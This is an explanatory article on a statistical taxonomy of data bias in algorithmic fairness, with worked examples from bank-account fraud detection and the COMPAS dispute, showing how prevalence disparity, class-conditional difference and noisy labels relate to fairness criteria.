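# A statistical taxonomy of data bias: how a protected attribute, other features and the label depend on one another, and what the taxonomy cannot tell apart

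## The setting: a protected attribute, other features and a label

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether automated decisions treat some groups of people worse than others. Most of these decisions come from a classifier, a program that learns from labelled past cases to put new cases into one of two classes: will repay or will default, ill or healthy, fraudulent or honest. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as age, sex or ethnicity that should not put anyone at a wrongful disadvantage.

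People often blame "biased data" when a classifier turns out to be unfair, but the term is loose. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) complain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that researchers mostly describe data biases in words and rarely quantify them. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tried to define the term precisely in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*. They call a dataset biased with respect to a protected attribute when the rest of the data statistically depends on that attribute, and they sort this dependence into a few conditions. In their notation, X stands for all the features the classifier may use, Y for the label to be predicted, Z for the protected attribute, and Ŷ for the classifier's prediction.

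### An application for a bank account

Some people who apply online for a bank account are fraudsters using a stolen or invented identity. They then use up the account's line of credit or receive illicit payments through it, and the bank bears the loss because it cannot trace them. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents a public synthetic dataset based on real online applications. Each application has thirty features, denoted X. Some come straight from the form, such as employment status. The bank derives others from it, such as whether the phone number is valid or how often applications arrive from the same postal area. The label Y is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest application.

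Jesus and colleagues define Z by splitting the applicants at age 50. In the original bank data, about 80% of applicants were in the younger group, with a fraud rate near 1%, and about 20% were in the older group, with a rate near 2%. They chose 50 as a compromise between group size and the gap in fraud rates, and they encourage others to try different cut-offs. The higher rate in the older group does not mean that older people commit more fraud, because Z is based on the age given on the form. A fraudster may well choose to impersonate a pensioner, since banks tend to give older customers larger lines of credit, and would then be counted in the older group.

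### Independence and conditional independence

Two things are independent when learning one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a commuter's bus is late on 30 of 100 working days. It is late on 19 of the 42 days when the commuter carries an umbrella (45%) and on 11 of the 58 days when the commuter doesn't (19%). Carrying an umbrella and the bus being late are therefore dependent.

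We now separate the days by weather. The commuter has an umbrella on 36 of the 40 rainy days. The bus is late on 18 of those 36 days and on 2 of the 4 rainy days without an umbrella, which is half in each case. On the 60 dry days, the bus is late on 1 of the 6 days with an umbrella and on 9 of the 54 without, which is one in six in each case. Once we know the weather, the umbrella adds no information about whether the bus is late, which means that umbrella and lateness are *conditionally independent* given the weather.

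Two variables can also be independent overall but dependent once a third is known. Suppose someone tosses two coins and rings a bell whenever they match. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees the first coin knows how the second landed. Neither independence overall nor independence given a third variable guarantees the other, so a taxonomy of dependence has to treat them separately.

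P[Y] is the distribution of the label over all applications, and P[Y|Z], read "Y given Z", is its distribution within an age group. With the bank's approximate figures, the overall fraud rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.2%. Neither group has this rate, so P[Y] ≠ P[Y|Z] and fraud depends on age group.

P[X|Y,Z] is the distribution of the features within each of four groups of applications: honest and younger, honest and older, fraudulent and younger, and fraudulent and older. P[X|Y] = P[X|Y,Z] means that age group makes no difference to the distribution of features among honest applications or among fraudulent ones. P[X|Y,Z] can differ greatly from P[Y|X,Z]. In the older group, for example, the first gives the share of frauds that have an invalid phone number, while the second gives the share of applications with an invalid phone number that are fraudulent.

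### Errors, counted by group

In an invented example with 10,000 applications, the group sizes and fraud rates are the same as above, and X is a single feature, an invalid phone number. In both age groups, half of fraudulent applications and 5% of honest ones have an invalid number. The simplest classifier flags every application with an invalid number and no others.

| | Aged 50 or under | Over 50 | All |
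| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud, flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Fraud, missed | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Honest, flagged | 396 | 98 | 494 |
| Honest, let through | 7,524 | 1,862 | 9,386 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of honest applications that the classifier wrongly flags, here 494 of 9,880, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of frauds that it misses, here 60 of 120, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent, here 60 of 554, or about 11%, so roughly eight of every nine flagged applications are honest. Accuracy is a poor measure for such data because a classifier that flags nobody gets 98.8% of cases right. The Feedzai researchers therefore fix the overall false positive rate at 5%, a ceiling that banks commonly require, and then measure how much fraud the classifier catches.

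In the fraud case, "positive" always means fraud, so a false positive is an honest person who cannot open an account, and a false negative is a loss for the bank. Many writers on lending or hiring use "positive" for the outcome the applicant wants, which swaps the meanings of the two errors.

### Three families of fairness criteria

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) reduces the dozens of fairness criteria in the literature to three families. Each requires some statistic to be equal across groups, which amounts to a statement of independence.

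*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic or statistical parity, require Ŷ to be independent of Z. The phone check flags 5.45% of the younger group and 5.9% of the older, so it narrowly fails this criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro raise two objections to the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A firm can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. The criterion also rules out a classifier that is always right when the rate of the true outcome differs between groups.

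Hardt and colleagues proposed *equal error rates* instead, under the name equalized odds. The prediction may depend on the group, but only through the true label: Ŷ must be independent of Z given Y. For a yes-or-no label, this means every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The phone check meets this condition exactly, with rates of 5% and 50% in both columns. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people whose true outcome is the favourable one. For bank accounts, the equivalent is to compare false positive rates, since honest applicants are the ones with a claim to an account. Jesus and colleagues use this measure. Critics of equal error rates point out that the most accurate classifier will generally have unequal rates when the outcome is more common in some groups than in others, so enforcing equality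 can reduce accuracy in some group. The textbook defends the criterion on the grounds that it directs attention to who is harmed by mistakes. However, its usefulness depends on the quality of the labels.

Under the last family of criteria, a prediction must mean the same thing regardless of who receives it. *Equal precision* requires flags to be correct equally often in each group. If the classifier gives a score, the corresponding criterion is *calibration* within groups. For example, about 30% of the applications that score 0.3 should be fraudulent in each group. In symbols, Y must be independent of Z given the prediction or score. The phone check fails badly, with a precision of 9% in the younger group (40 of 436) and 17% in the older (20 of 118), because its error rates are the same in both groups but fraud is twice as common in the older one.

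That failure extends beyond the example. The textbook's chapter *Classification* proves that when the rate of a yes-or-no label differs between groups, no two of the three criteria can hold together, except in degenerate cases such as a classifier whose output is unrelated to the label or one that never raises a false alarm. Calibration is often the easiest of the three to achieve. Ordinary training tends to produce it when the features reveal group membership. In the chapter's example, a standard model that predicts income from US census data is close to calibrated for the largest racial groups and for both sexes. A developer who reports calibration may therefore have done nothing to make the model fairer.

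### Where the taxonomy came from

The taxonomy appeared in two workshop papers in the summer of 2022. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) applies it to systems whose decisions alter the data they later learn from, and was written for a workshop on changing environments at ICML, a machine learning conference. Pombal and colleagues treated the taxonomy more fully in a paper for an August workshop on finance at KDD, a data mining conference.

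Researchers disagreed at the time about where unfairness comes from. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical essay written in January 2022, illustrates this with a Twitter dispute from June 2020. A program for sharpening blurry photographs had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, called the idea of an impartial model a myth and argued that some design choices do less harm than others, and that changing them can be easier than collecting comprehensive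 data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, the argument is also that repairing the data requires someone to know in advance which attributes matter and to have reliable records of them, which is rare.

Stinson gives a good example of a bias that better data would not cure. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The data had no errors, and changing it would have meant changing families' names. Alphabetical order did no harm at an exam Stinson once supervised, where it put about 80 students with Z surnames, nearly all of them Asian, in one hall, because every hall had the same desks and light. The harm to the schoolchildren required both an uneven distribution of names and a rule that rationed teachers by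 name. Pombal and colleagues likewise hold that unfairness in classifiers arises from the interaction of model and data. They wanted the taxonomy so that they could vary the data in a controlled way and observe how different algorithms behaved.

Later work takes the same approach. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) cite the 2022 work when they trace performance gaps to differences between groups in inputs and labels. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) separates P[Y|Z] from P[X|Y,Z] to examine what happens to a fixed model when a disease becomes more common in one group but patients with the same diagnosis look the same as before. This could happen, for example, if new diagnostic criteria fit that group better.

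Most lists of bias sort it by origin. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 list separates bias that existed in society before the system, bias from technical limits, and bias that emerges in use. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, identify seven sources by following the stages of building a system. These include historical bias (the data accurately record an unjust world), representation bias (the sample has too little data on part of the population) and measurement bias (a recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the real one). The Feedzai taxonomy instead sorts bias by how it appears in the distribution, regardless of its cause. That makes it easier to write as a formula and avoids some difficult decisions about origin. Stinson, for example, could not decide where in the 1996 list to put Street Bump, an app that reported potholes mostly from richer areas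 because more people there had smartphones. But the origin of a bias often determines the remedy. Suresh and Guttag imagine a model that misses heart attacks in women and another that underrates female job applicants. More data on women helps the first model but not the second, because its labels are human ratings that already contain the prejudice. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses a scheme partway between the two approaches. With chest X-rays as its example, it distinguishes a disease that is more common among the men in the data, a disease that looks more severe in one sex because it is diagnosed later, and a disease that hospitals annotate under different policies for each sex. Each is a shift in a particular distribution, but finding its cause still takes an expert in the field.

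### Data and classifier

The bias conditions concern only the joint distribution of X, Y and Z in a dataset, so they can hold before anyone has trained a classifier. The three fairness criteria concern Ŷ, Y and Z, so they require a classifier, and two classifiers trained on the same data can differ on them. In the invented example, the data show a dependence because fraud is twice as common in the older group, while the phone check has equal error rates but unequal precision across groups. Elsewhere, the term "data bias" often covers both the data and the classifier's behaviour. The ISO definition that Ceccon and colleagues adopt includes any property of data that, if not addressed, leads to systems that perform better for some groups than for others. Pombal and colleagues define bias without reference to how a particular classifier behaves. Under their definition, biased data makes it possible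 for a classifier to be unfair but doesn't guarantee it.

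## The conditions that count as data bias

Pombal and colleagues begin with one broad condition and then name narrower ones. The *base condition* holds when the joint distribution of features and label differs between groups:

P[X,Y] ≠ P[X,Y|Z]

A joint distribution gives the share of people who have each combination of features and label. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as an invalid phone number, there are four combinations, and the base condition holds if any of them is more common in one age group than in the other. When the condition fails, knowing an applicant's features and label doesn't help in guessing the applicant's group.

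Pombal and colleagues use ≠ for a statistically significant difference, so whether their conditions hold depends partly on the size of the dataset. Even a tiny difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. Here ≠ means "not identical" and applies to exact distributions, because the logic is easier to follow without sampling error.

### Prevalence disparity and class-conditional difference

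*Prevalence disparity* means that the share of positive labels differs between groups:

P[Y] ≠ P[Y|Z]

Prevalence disparity does not involve the features. Jesus and colleagues built Variant II of their bank dataset with two age groups that are equal in size but have fraud rates of 0.4% and 1.9%. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a medical example in which the rate of a disease differs by race because access to healthcare is unequal. A dataset's makers can also avoid the disparity through their choice of contents. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the makers of FairFace, a collection of face photographs, did this, whereas the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays does have a prevalence disparity.

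*Class-conditional difference* means that people with the same label have differently distributed features in different groups:

P[X|Y] ≠ P[X|Y,Z]

Pombal and colleagues illustrate this with a score for how likely an applicant's e-mail address is to be fake. Fraudsters who pose as older people use fake addresses to open accounts. The researchers conclude that the score will be better at detecting fraud among applicants who claim to be older, even if both age groups have the same fraud rate. This requires a class-conditional difference, which means that either fraudsters in the older group have suspicious addresses more often than fraudsters in the younger group, or honest older applicants have them less often than honest younger ones. Jones and Glocker describe a medical example in which clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the scans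 of ill patients look different depending on where the patients live.

### Why these two conditions cover every case

The multiplication rule of probability splits the joint distribution within a group into exactly these two parts:

P[X,Y|Z] = P[Y|Z] · P[X|Y,Z]

For instance, if 10% of a group's applications are fraudulent and 80% of those have a fake address, then 8% of the group's applications are fraudulent and have a fake address. For the whole population, the same rule gives P[X,Y] = P[Y] · P[X|Y].

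If there is neither prevalence disparity nor class-conditional difference, then P[Y|Z] = P[Y] and P[X|Y,Z] = P[X|Y]. The two products are therefore equal, so the base condition also fails.

Suppose the base condition fails, so that P[X,Y|Z] = P[X,Y] for every combination of values. Summing over X gives P[Y|Z] = P[Y], so there is no prevalence disparity. Dividing each joint probability by the probability of its label then gives P[X|Y,Z] = P[X|Y], so there is no class-conditional difference either.

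The base condition therefore holds exactly when at least one of the other two does. One might have thought that a difference in prevalence and a difference in features could offset each other and leave the joint distribution unchanged. They can't, because anyone who has the joint distribution can add it up to get the prevalence, so a difference in prevalence always leaves a trace. (The division requires both labels to occur in every group. If a label occurs in one group and never in another, prevalence disparity already holds.)

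### Three pairs of groups

In three invented datasets, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and X is a single yes-or-no feature. Only group B differs between the datasets. Group A always has 100 positives, and X = 1 for 80% of its positives and 10% of its negatives.

| | Group A | Group B, case (i) | Group B, case (ii) | Group B, case (iii) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, X = 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50 |
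| Positive, X = 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Negative, X = 1 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 270 |
| Negative, X = 0 | 810 | 810 | 720 | 630 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| X = 1 among positives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| X = 1 among negatives | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| X = 1 in the whole group | 17% | 17% | 24% | 32% |

In case (i) the groups are identical and no condition holds. In case (ii) group B has twice as many positives as group A, but the feature is equally common among positives in both groups, and likewise among negatives, so there is prevalence disparity without class-conditional difference. In case (iii) the prevalence is equal, but the feature is less common among positives and more common among negatives in group B than in group A, so there is class-conditional difference without prevalence disparity. Case (iii) has the same structure as the e-mail example, with group A as the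 applicants who claim to be older.

### The amount of dependence

Information theory can replace these yes-or-no conditions with quantities. The entropy of a variable, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information I(Y;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y) is the average drop in uncertainty about a person's group when we learn the label, and it is zero exactly when Y and Z are independent. The conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|X,Y) is the further average drop when we also learn the features, and it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent given Y. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, use such quantities to measure how far a classifier departs from a fairness criterion.

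The amounts for the two conditions add up to the amount for the base condition:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

We can also prove the equivalence by tracking our uncertainty about which group a person belongs to. It starts at H(Z), falls to H(Z|Y) when we learn the label, and falls again to H(Z|X,Y) when we also learn the features. The total fall is the sum of these two steps. Neither step can be negative, so the total is zero only if both are zero.

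The two groups are equally large in all three cases, so the uncertainty about a person's group starts at 1 bit. In case (ii), 200 of the 300 positives belong to group B, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about a positive person's group. Of the 1,700 negatives, 800 belong to group B, which leaves 0.998 bits. Positives are 15% of all people, so the weighted average is 0.986 bits, and knowing the label removes about 0.014 bits. Learning X as well removes nothing more, because X has the same rates in both groups among people with the same label.

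In case (iii) the label removes no uncertainty about group membership, because each group has 100 positives and 900 negatives. The feature then removes 0.073 bits among positives and 0.047 among negatives. The average, weighted by their population shares of 10% and 90%, is about 0.049 bits. Negatives contribute 0.042 of that because there are nine times as many of them, even though the gap between groups in the feature's rate is wider among positives.

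These figures are all small compared with the maximum of 1 bit, but in case (ii) one group has double the prevalence of the other, so a low figure is not evidence that a disparity is harmless. The figure also depends on group size. If group B in case (ii) had 100 people instead of 1,000, with all its rates unchanged, the mutual information would drop from 0.014 to 0.005 bits. Hertweck and Räz divide one of their fairness measures by the entropy of the protected attribute to get a scale from 0 to 1. The same division here gives 0.012 for the smaller group B and 0.014 for the larger, so it removes most of the effect of size. Hertweck and Räz say the philosophical meaning of values between 0 and 1 is an open question.

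They call I(Y;Z), the amount of prevalence disparity, the "legacy" term, because it depends only on the existing labels and groups, and no change to a classifier can alter it.

### Proxies

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that predicts the protected attribute. The feature in case (ii) is a weak proxy, since X = 1 for 17% of group A and 24% of group B. This gap arises without any class-conditional difference, because positives have X = 1 more often than negatives do and group B has a higher proportion of positives. In both groups, the share of people with X = 1 is 10% plus 0.7 times the prevalence, which is 10% + 7% in group A and 10% + 14% in group B. Prevalence disparity makes every feature that helps to predict the label a proxy, unless a class-conditional difference happens to cancel the effect.

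Proxies therefore need no separate place in the taxonomy. If the distribution of features differs between groups, so does the joint distribution of features and label. The base condition then holds, so there is prevalence disparity, class-conditional difference or both. Ceccon and colleagues list proxies separately in their paper's title, beside underrepresentation and label bias. The separate name is convenient, but proxies don't involve another kind of dependence between X, Y and Z.

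The base condition can also hold without a proxy. Suppose group A is as before, and group B has 100 positives, 50 of them with X = 1, and 900 negatives, 120 of them with X = 1. Both groups then have a prevalence of 10%, and X = 1 for 17% of each. The label and the feature each give no information about a person's group on their own, but together they do, since 50 of the 70 positives with X = 0 are in group B. The mutual information is about 0.009 bits, and all of it comes from the combination, much as the bell and the first coin together determine the second coin. Pombal and colleagues write that the base condition requires Z to be related to "either X, Y, or both". Here Z is independent of X and of Y separately, so that wording is right only if "both" includes X and Y taken as a pair.

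### Splitting by features first

The multiplication rule also works in the other order:

P[X,Y|Z] = P[X|Z] · P[Y|X,Z]

P[X|Z] is the distribution of features in each group, and differences in it between groups make proxies possible. It can be calculated without labels. P[Y|X,Z] is how often people with given features in each group are positive. When it differs between groups, the same features indicate a different chance of a positive label depending on the group. In case (ii), 80 of the 170 people with X = 1 in group A are positive (47%), against 160 of 240 in group B (67%). In case (iii), the share in group B is 50 of 320 (16%). Someone predicting Y from X would want to know these percentages, but the tables of feature rates by label do not show them directly.

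The two orders divide the same total differently. In bits:

| | Case (i) | Case (ii) | Case (iii) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label first: learning the label | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Label first: then learning the feature | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Feature first: learning the feature | 0 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Feature first: then learning the label | 0 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Total | 0 | 0.014 | 0.049 |

Case (ii) has one difference if we start from the label and two if we start from the feature. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, and that in both groups half of the people with X = 1 are positive and 5% of the others are, but that X = 1 for 200 people in group A and 400 in group B. If we start from the feature, only the frequency of X = 1 differs. If we start from the label, there are two differences. Group A has 140 positives and group B has 230, which is prevalence disparity,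 and X = 1 for 71% of the positives in group A and 87% of those in group B, which is class-conditional difference.

Whether such a dataset is biased depends on the definition. It meets the base condition for bias, but *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* describes a distribution as unbiased when the mapping from inputs to labels is consistent across groups, as it is here. The paper's formal definition is about features rather than the group itself, and requires that features caused by the protected attribute add nothing to the prediction once the features caused by the disease are known. With photographs of skin lesions, for example, the dataset is unbiased if the pigmentation of the surrounding skin doesn't improve a prediction that already takes the lesion into account.

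A predictor that sees only X has to work with P[Y|X], which mixes the groups together. Jones and Glocker write the mixture out:

P[Y|X] = Σ P[Y|X,Z=z] · P[Z=z|X], summed over the groups z

In case (ii), 410 people have X = 1, of whom 170 are in group A and 240 in group B. The mixture is (170/410) × 47% + (240/410) × 67%, or about 59%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. The weights P[Z|X] express *group predictability*, meaning how well one can predict the protected attribute from the features. If the features reveal the group almost completely, one weight is close to 1 and each person gets a figure close to their own group's rate. If the features reveal nothing about the group, the weights are each group's share of the population. Jones and Glocker found that real images fall at various points between these extremes. Classifiers could tell a patient's sex almost perfectly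 from chest X-rays, but only weakly from photographs of the retina.

### Noisy labels

The *noisy-labels condition* compares recorded labels with true ones:

P*[Y|X,Z] ≠ P[Y|X,Z]

P* is the distribution of the recorded data, and P is the true distribution. A bank that rejects an application as fraudulent never finds out whether it was. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal and colleagues say it is common practice to train later models on such rejections as if they were confirmed frauds, so the honest applicants among them are mislabelled. In Jones and Glocker's radiology example, a language model extracts disease labels from doctors' reports, and the quality of the labels depends on the language of the report.

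Noisy labels do not imply the base condition, although both 2022 workshop papers state that they do. In case (i), the groups are identical. If whoever records the labels overlooks one positive in ten in each group, regardless of X, each group has 90 recorded positives, 72 of them with X = 1. Among people with X = 1, the recorded share of positives is 72 of 170 (42%) but the true share is 80 of 170 (47%), so the noisy-labels condition holds. But the two groups are still identical in the recorded data, so the base condition fails.

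The mistake is easy to make because the other conditions compare one group with another, while this one compares a record with the truth. Reading the base condition as a claim about true labels doesn't help, since recording errors cannot change true labels. However, if the true data are the same in every group, the recorded data meet the base condition exactly when the errors make P*[Y|X,Z] differ between groups.

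Wang, Liu and Levy construct a case of this kind in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020). Half of each group is truly positive, and the features have the same relation to the true label in both groups. One group's labels are all correct. In the other group, each true negative has a 70% chance of being labeled positive. These errors alone raise that group's recorded prevalence to 85%, while the first group's stays at 50%. Errors concentrated in one group can also hide a real disparity in prevalence.

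*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning* defines "annotation disparity" as people with the same true condition receiving different labels depending on their group. This definition avoids the problem because it excludes errors that are equally common in every group.

In restating the taxonomy, Schweighofer and colleagues define noisy labels as P[Y|X] ≠ P[Y|X,Z], a formula that doesn't include the true label. Case (ii) satisfies this definition even if every label is correct, because 47% of people with X = 1 are positive in one group and 67% in the other. The formula describes a difference between groups in what the features indicate about the label, which may or may not come from errors. They also misprint the two splits by swapping P[X|Z] and P[Y|Z]. Under the misprinted version, the share of group A that is positive with X = 1 would be 80% × 17% = 13.6%, but the table has 80 people in 1,000,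 or 8%.

### Group size and changes after training

Pombal and colleagues add two "extensions", which they define as properties that do not imply the base condition but still matter for fairness. *Group-size disparity* means that the groups are not equally large. With N groups:

P[Z=z] ≠ 1/N

The bank's split of about 80% younger and 20% older applicants is an example. Group size is the one part of the full distribution that the base condition leaves out, as another use of the multiplication rule makes clear:

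P[X,Y,Z] = P[Z] · P[Y|Z] · P[X|Y,Z]

P[Z] can take any value while the other two factors stay the same in every group. To create such data, the Feedzai researchers randomly assigned real applications to two artificial groups, with a 90% chance of joining the larger one. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in size. Schweighofer and colleagues nevertheless count unequal group sizes as a bias in itself when they summarise the taxonomy.

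*Train-deployment disparity* means that the conditions in the training data differ from those where the model is tested or used:

BC(train) ≠ BC(deployment)

BC stands for the set of bias conditions that hold in a dataset. Jesus and colleagues give two examples. In their Variant IV, the groups have fraud rates of 0.3% and 1.7% in the first six months, which are the training data, and both have a rate of 1.5% in the last two months. In Variant V, fraud is easier to detect in one group during the first six months, but not afterwards.

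Since the formula compares sets of conditions, it does not detect changes in degree. If one group's fraud rate is five times the other's in training and twice the other's in deployment, prevalence disparity holds in both datasets, so the sets match even though the data have changed a great deal. The formula also requires at least one of the two datasets to have some bias condition, since two empty sets would be equal. This extension is therefore less independent of the other conditions than group-size disparity is.

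Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, define one such change more exactly. P[Y|Z] may change between training and deployment, but P[X|Y,Z] must stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common in one group but its symptoms do not change. They distinguish this from a demographic shift, in which P[Z] changes but P[X,Y|Z] does not. The two shifts can happen together.

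They say the assumption that P[X|Y,Z] stays fixed is most plausible when the change comes from people's baseline risk or exposure. It is much less plausible for fraud. In Pombal and colleagues' scenario of adaptive fraudsters, people in one group learn which features reveal their fraud and change their behaviour. Fraud may be as common as before, but the features of fraud cases are different, so P[X|Y,Z] changes.

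### Differences between the 2022 papers

The three papers that the Feedzai researchers published in 2022 differ in which conditions they list and what they call some of them.

| Condition | Pombal and colleagues, fraud paper | Pombal and colleagues, *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* | Jesus and colleagues, dataset paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base condition | Protected attribute bias | Base bias condition | Formula appears under "separability disparity" |
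| Prevalence disparity | Prevalence disparity | Not listed | Prevalence disparity |
| Class-conditional difference | Group-wise distinct class-conditional distribution | Group-wise class-conditional distribution bias | Described as "separability disparity" |
| Noisy-labels condition | Noisy labels | Noisy labels bias | Not listed |
| Group-size disparity | Extension | Not listed | Group size disparity |
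| Train-deployment disparity | Train-test disparities | Dynamic bias | Present in Variants IV and V, without a formula |

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* omits prevalence disparity from its list of conditions. Case (ii) therefore meets the paper's base condition but none of the narrower ones, because the labels in this case are correct and there is no class-conditional difference.

The dataset paper contains a more serious error. Jesus and colleagues define "separability disparity" as P[X,Y] ≠ P[X,Y|Z], which is the base condition. Prevalence disparity alone satisfies that formula, so every dataset with unequal fraud rates would also have separability disparity. They cannot have meant this, because in their summary of the datasets they leave the separability entry blank for the original bank data and for Variant II, both of which have unequal fraud rates.

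Their example suggests the intended meaning. Suppose people aged 20 to 40 are more likely to use cash machines in dark places, where criminals can more easily clone their cards. A machine's lighting then helps identify fraud in that age group but not in others. Variant III similarly adds two artificial features that make fraud easier to separate from honest applications in the majority group, while both groups have a fraud rate of 1.1%. The formula that fits both cases is the one for class-conditional difference, P[X|Y] ≠ P[X|Y,Z].

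Even with that correction, "separability" is too narrow a name. Suppose X = 1 for 80% of positives and 10% of negatives in one group, and for 20% of positives and 90% of negatives in the other. If a person's group is known, X separates the labels equally well in both groups, but X = 1 suggests a positive label in the first group and a negative label in the second. The groups therefore have a large class-conditional difference but no difference in separability. The name is also ambiguous, because Jones and Glocker use "subgroup separability" for group predictability, which is how well the groups, rather than the labels, can be told apart.

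## From biased data to an unfair classifier

According to Pombal and colleagues, biased data can make a classifier unfair but does not necessarily do so. The bias conditions themselves determine what unfairness is possible. The simplest case is an *unaware* classifier, which does not receive the protected attribute, so its prediction is a function of the features alone, Ŷ = f(X). The results for this case apply to whole populations, so they involve no sampling error.

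### Three cases for an unaware classifier

If there is neither prevalence disparity nor class-conditional difference, the features and label have the same joint distribution in every group. Because f applies the same rule to everyone, Ŷ and Y also have the same joint distribution in every group. Selection rates, error rates and precision depend only on that distribution, so all three fairness criteria hold. They hold even if f is very inaccurate, because it is equally inaccurate for every group.

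Now suppose there is prevalence disparity alone. Among people with the same label, X has the same distribution in every group, and therefore so does f(X). In symbols, P[Ŷ|Y,Z] = P[Ŷ|Y], which is the definition of equal error rates. The other two criteria fail. If a group has prevalence p, and the detection rate is the share of positives that the classifier catches (1 − FNR), then

selection rate = FPR + p · (detection rate − FPR)

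precision = p · detection rate / selection rate

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Both quantities rise with p for any classifier that flags positives more often than negatives. (The exception is a classifier that never raises a false alarm, whose precision is 100% everywhere.)

With a class-conditional difference, nothing guarantees equal error rates any more, because f(X) can have one distribution among the negatives of group A and another among the negatives of group B. This can happen even if the groups have the same prevalence. The three invented datasets from the previous section illustrate all this with the simplest classifier, Ŷ = X, which flags everyone who has the feature:

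| | Group A | Group B, case (i) | Group B, case (ii) | Group B, case (iii) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 17% | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| Precision | 47% | 47% | 67% | 16% |

In case (iii), positives are equally common in both groups, but the classifier misses more of group B's positives than of group A's and wrongly flags group B's negatives at three times the rate of group A's.

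A class-conditional difference can lead to unequal error rates, but it doesn't have to, because the classifier may ignore the features that differ or the differences may cancel. There is always some unaware classifier with unequal error rates, however. If the features of negatives are distributed differently in two groups, some set of feature values is more common among the negatives of one group, and a classifier that flags exactly those values has unequal false positive rates. The same argument applies to positives and false negative rates. If only prevalence differs, a classifier that flags everyone has unequal precision, since its precision in each group equals that group's prevalence.

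So the base condition holds exactly when at least one unaware classifier violates at least one of the three criteria. This is a weak sense of "potential", and how easily a developer can avoid unfairness depends on which of the two narrower conditions holds. At equal prevalence, a developer who has another feature that works equally well in both groups can use it to build a useful classifier that meets all three criteria. When prevalence differs, hardly any useful classifier can meet all three.

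### Chouldechova's identity and the impossibility result

The reason is a piece of arithmetic that Chouldechova (2017) set out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In a group with prevalence p, correctly flagged people make up p · (1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p) · FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − precision)/precision, by the definition of precision. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

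FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − FNR)

In case (ii), the odds p/(1 − p) are 1/9 in group A and 1/4 in group B, which is 2.25 times as high. Group A has 90 wrong flags for 80 correct ones and group B has 80 for 160, so the ratio of wrong to correct flags is 2.25 times as high in group A. These differences cancel, so the false positive rate is 10% in both groups.

If two groups have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate, the identity implies that they have the same odds and therefore the same prevalence. So when prevalence differs, a classifier cannot have the same precision and error rates in both groups unless it produces no false positives or no true positives.

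Chouldechova wrote the paper in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk that an American defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. These findings are compatible because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, which cover 6,150 black and white defendants, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, giving odds of 1.04 and 0.64. Any adjustment to the tool or its cutoff that kept precision equal would therefore leave the ratio of the false positive rate to the detection rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

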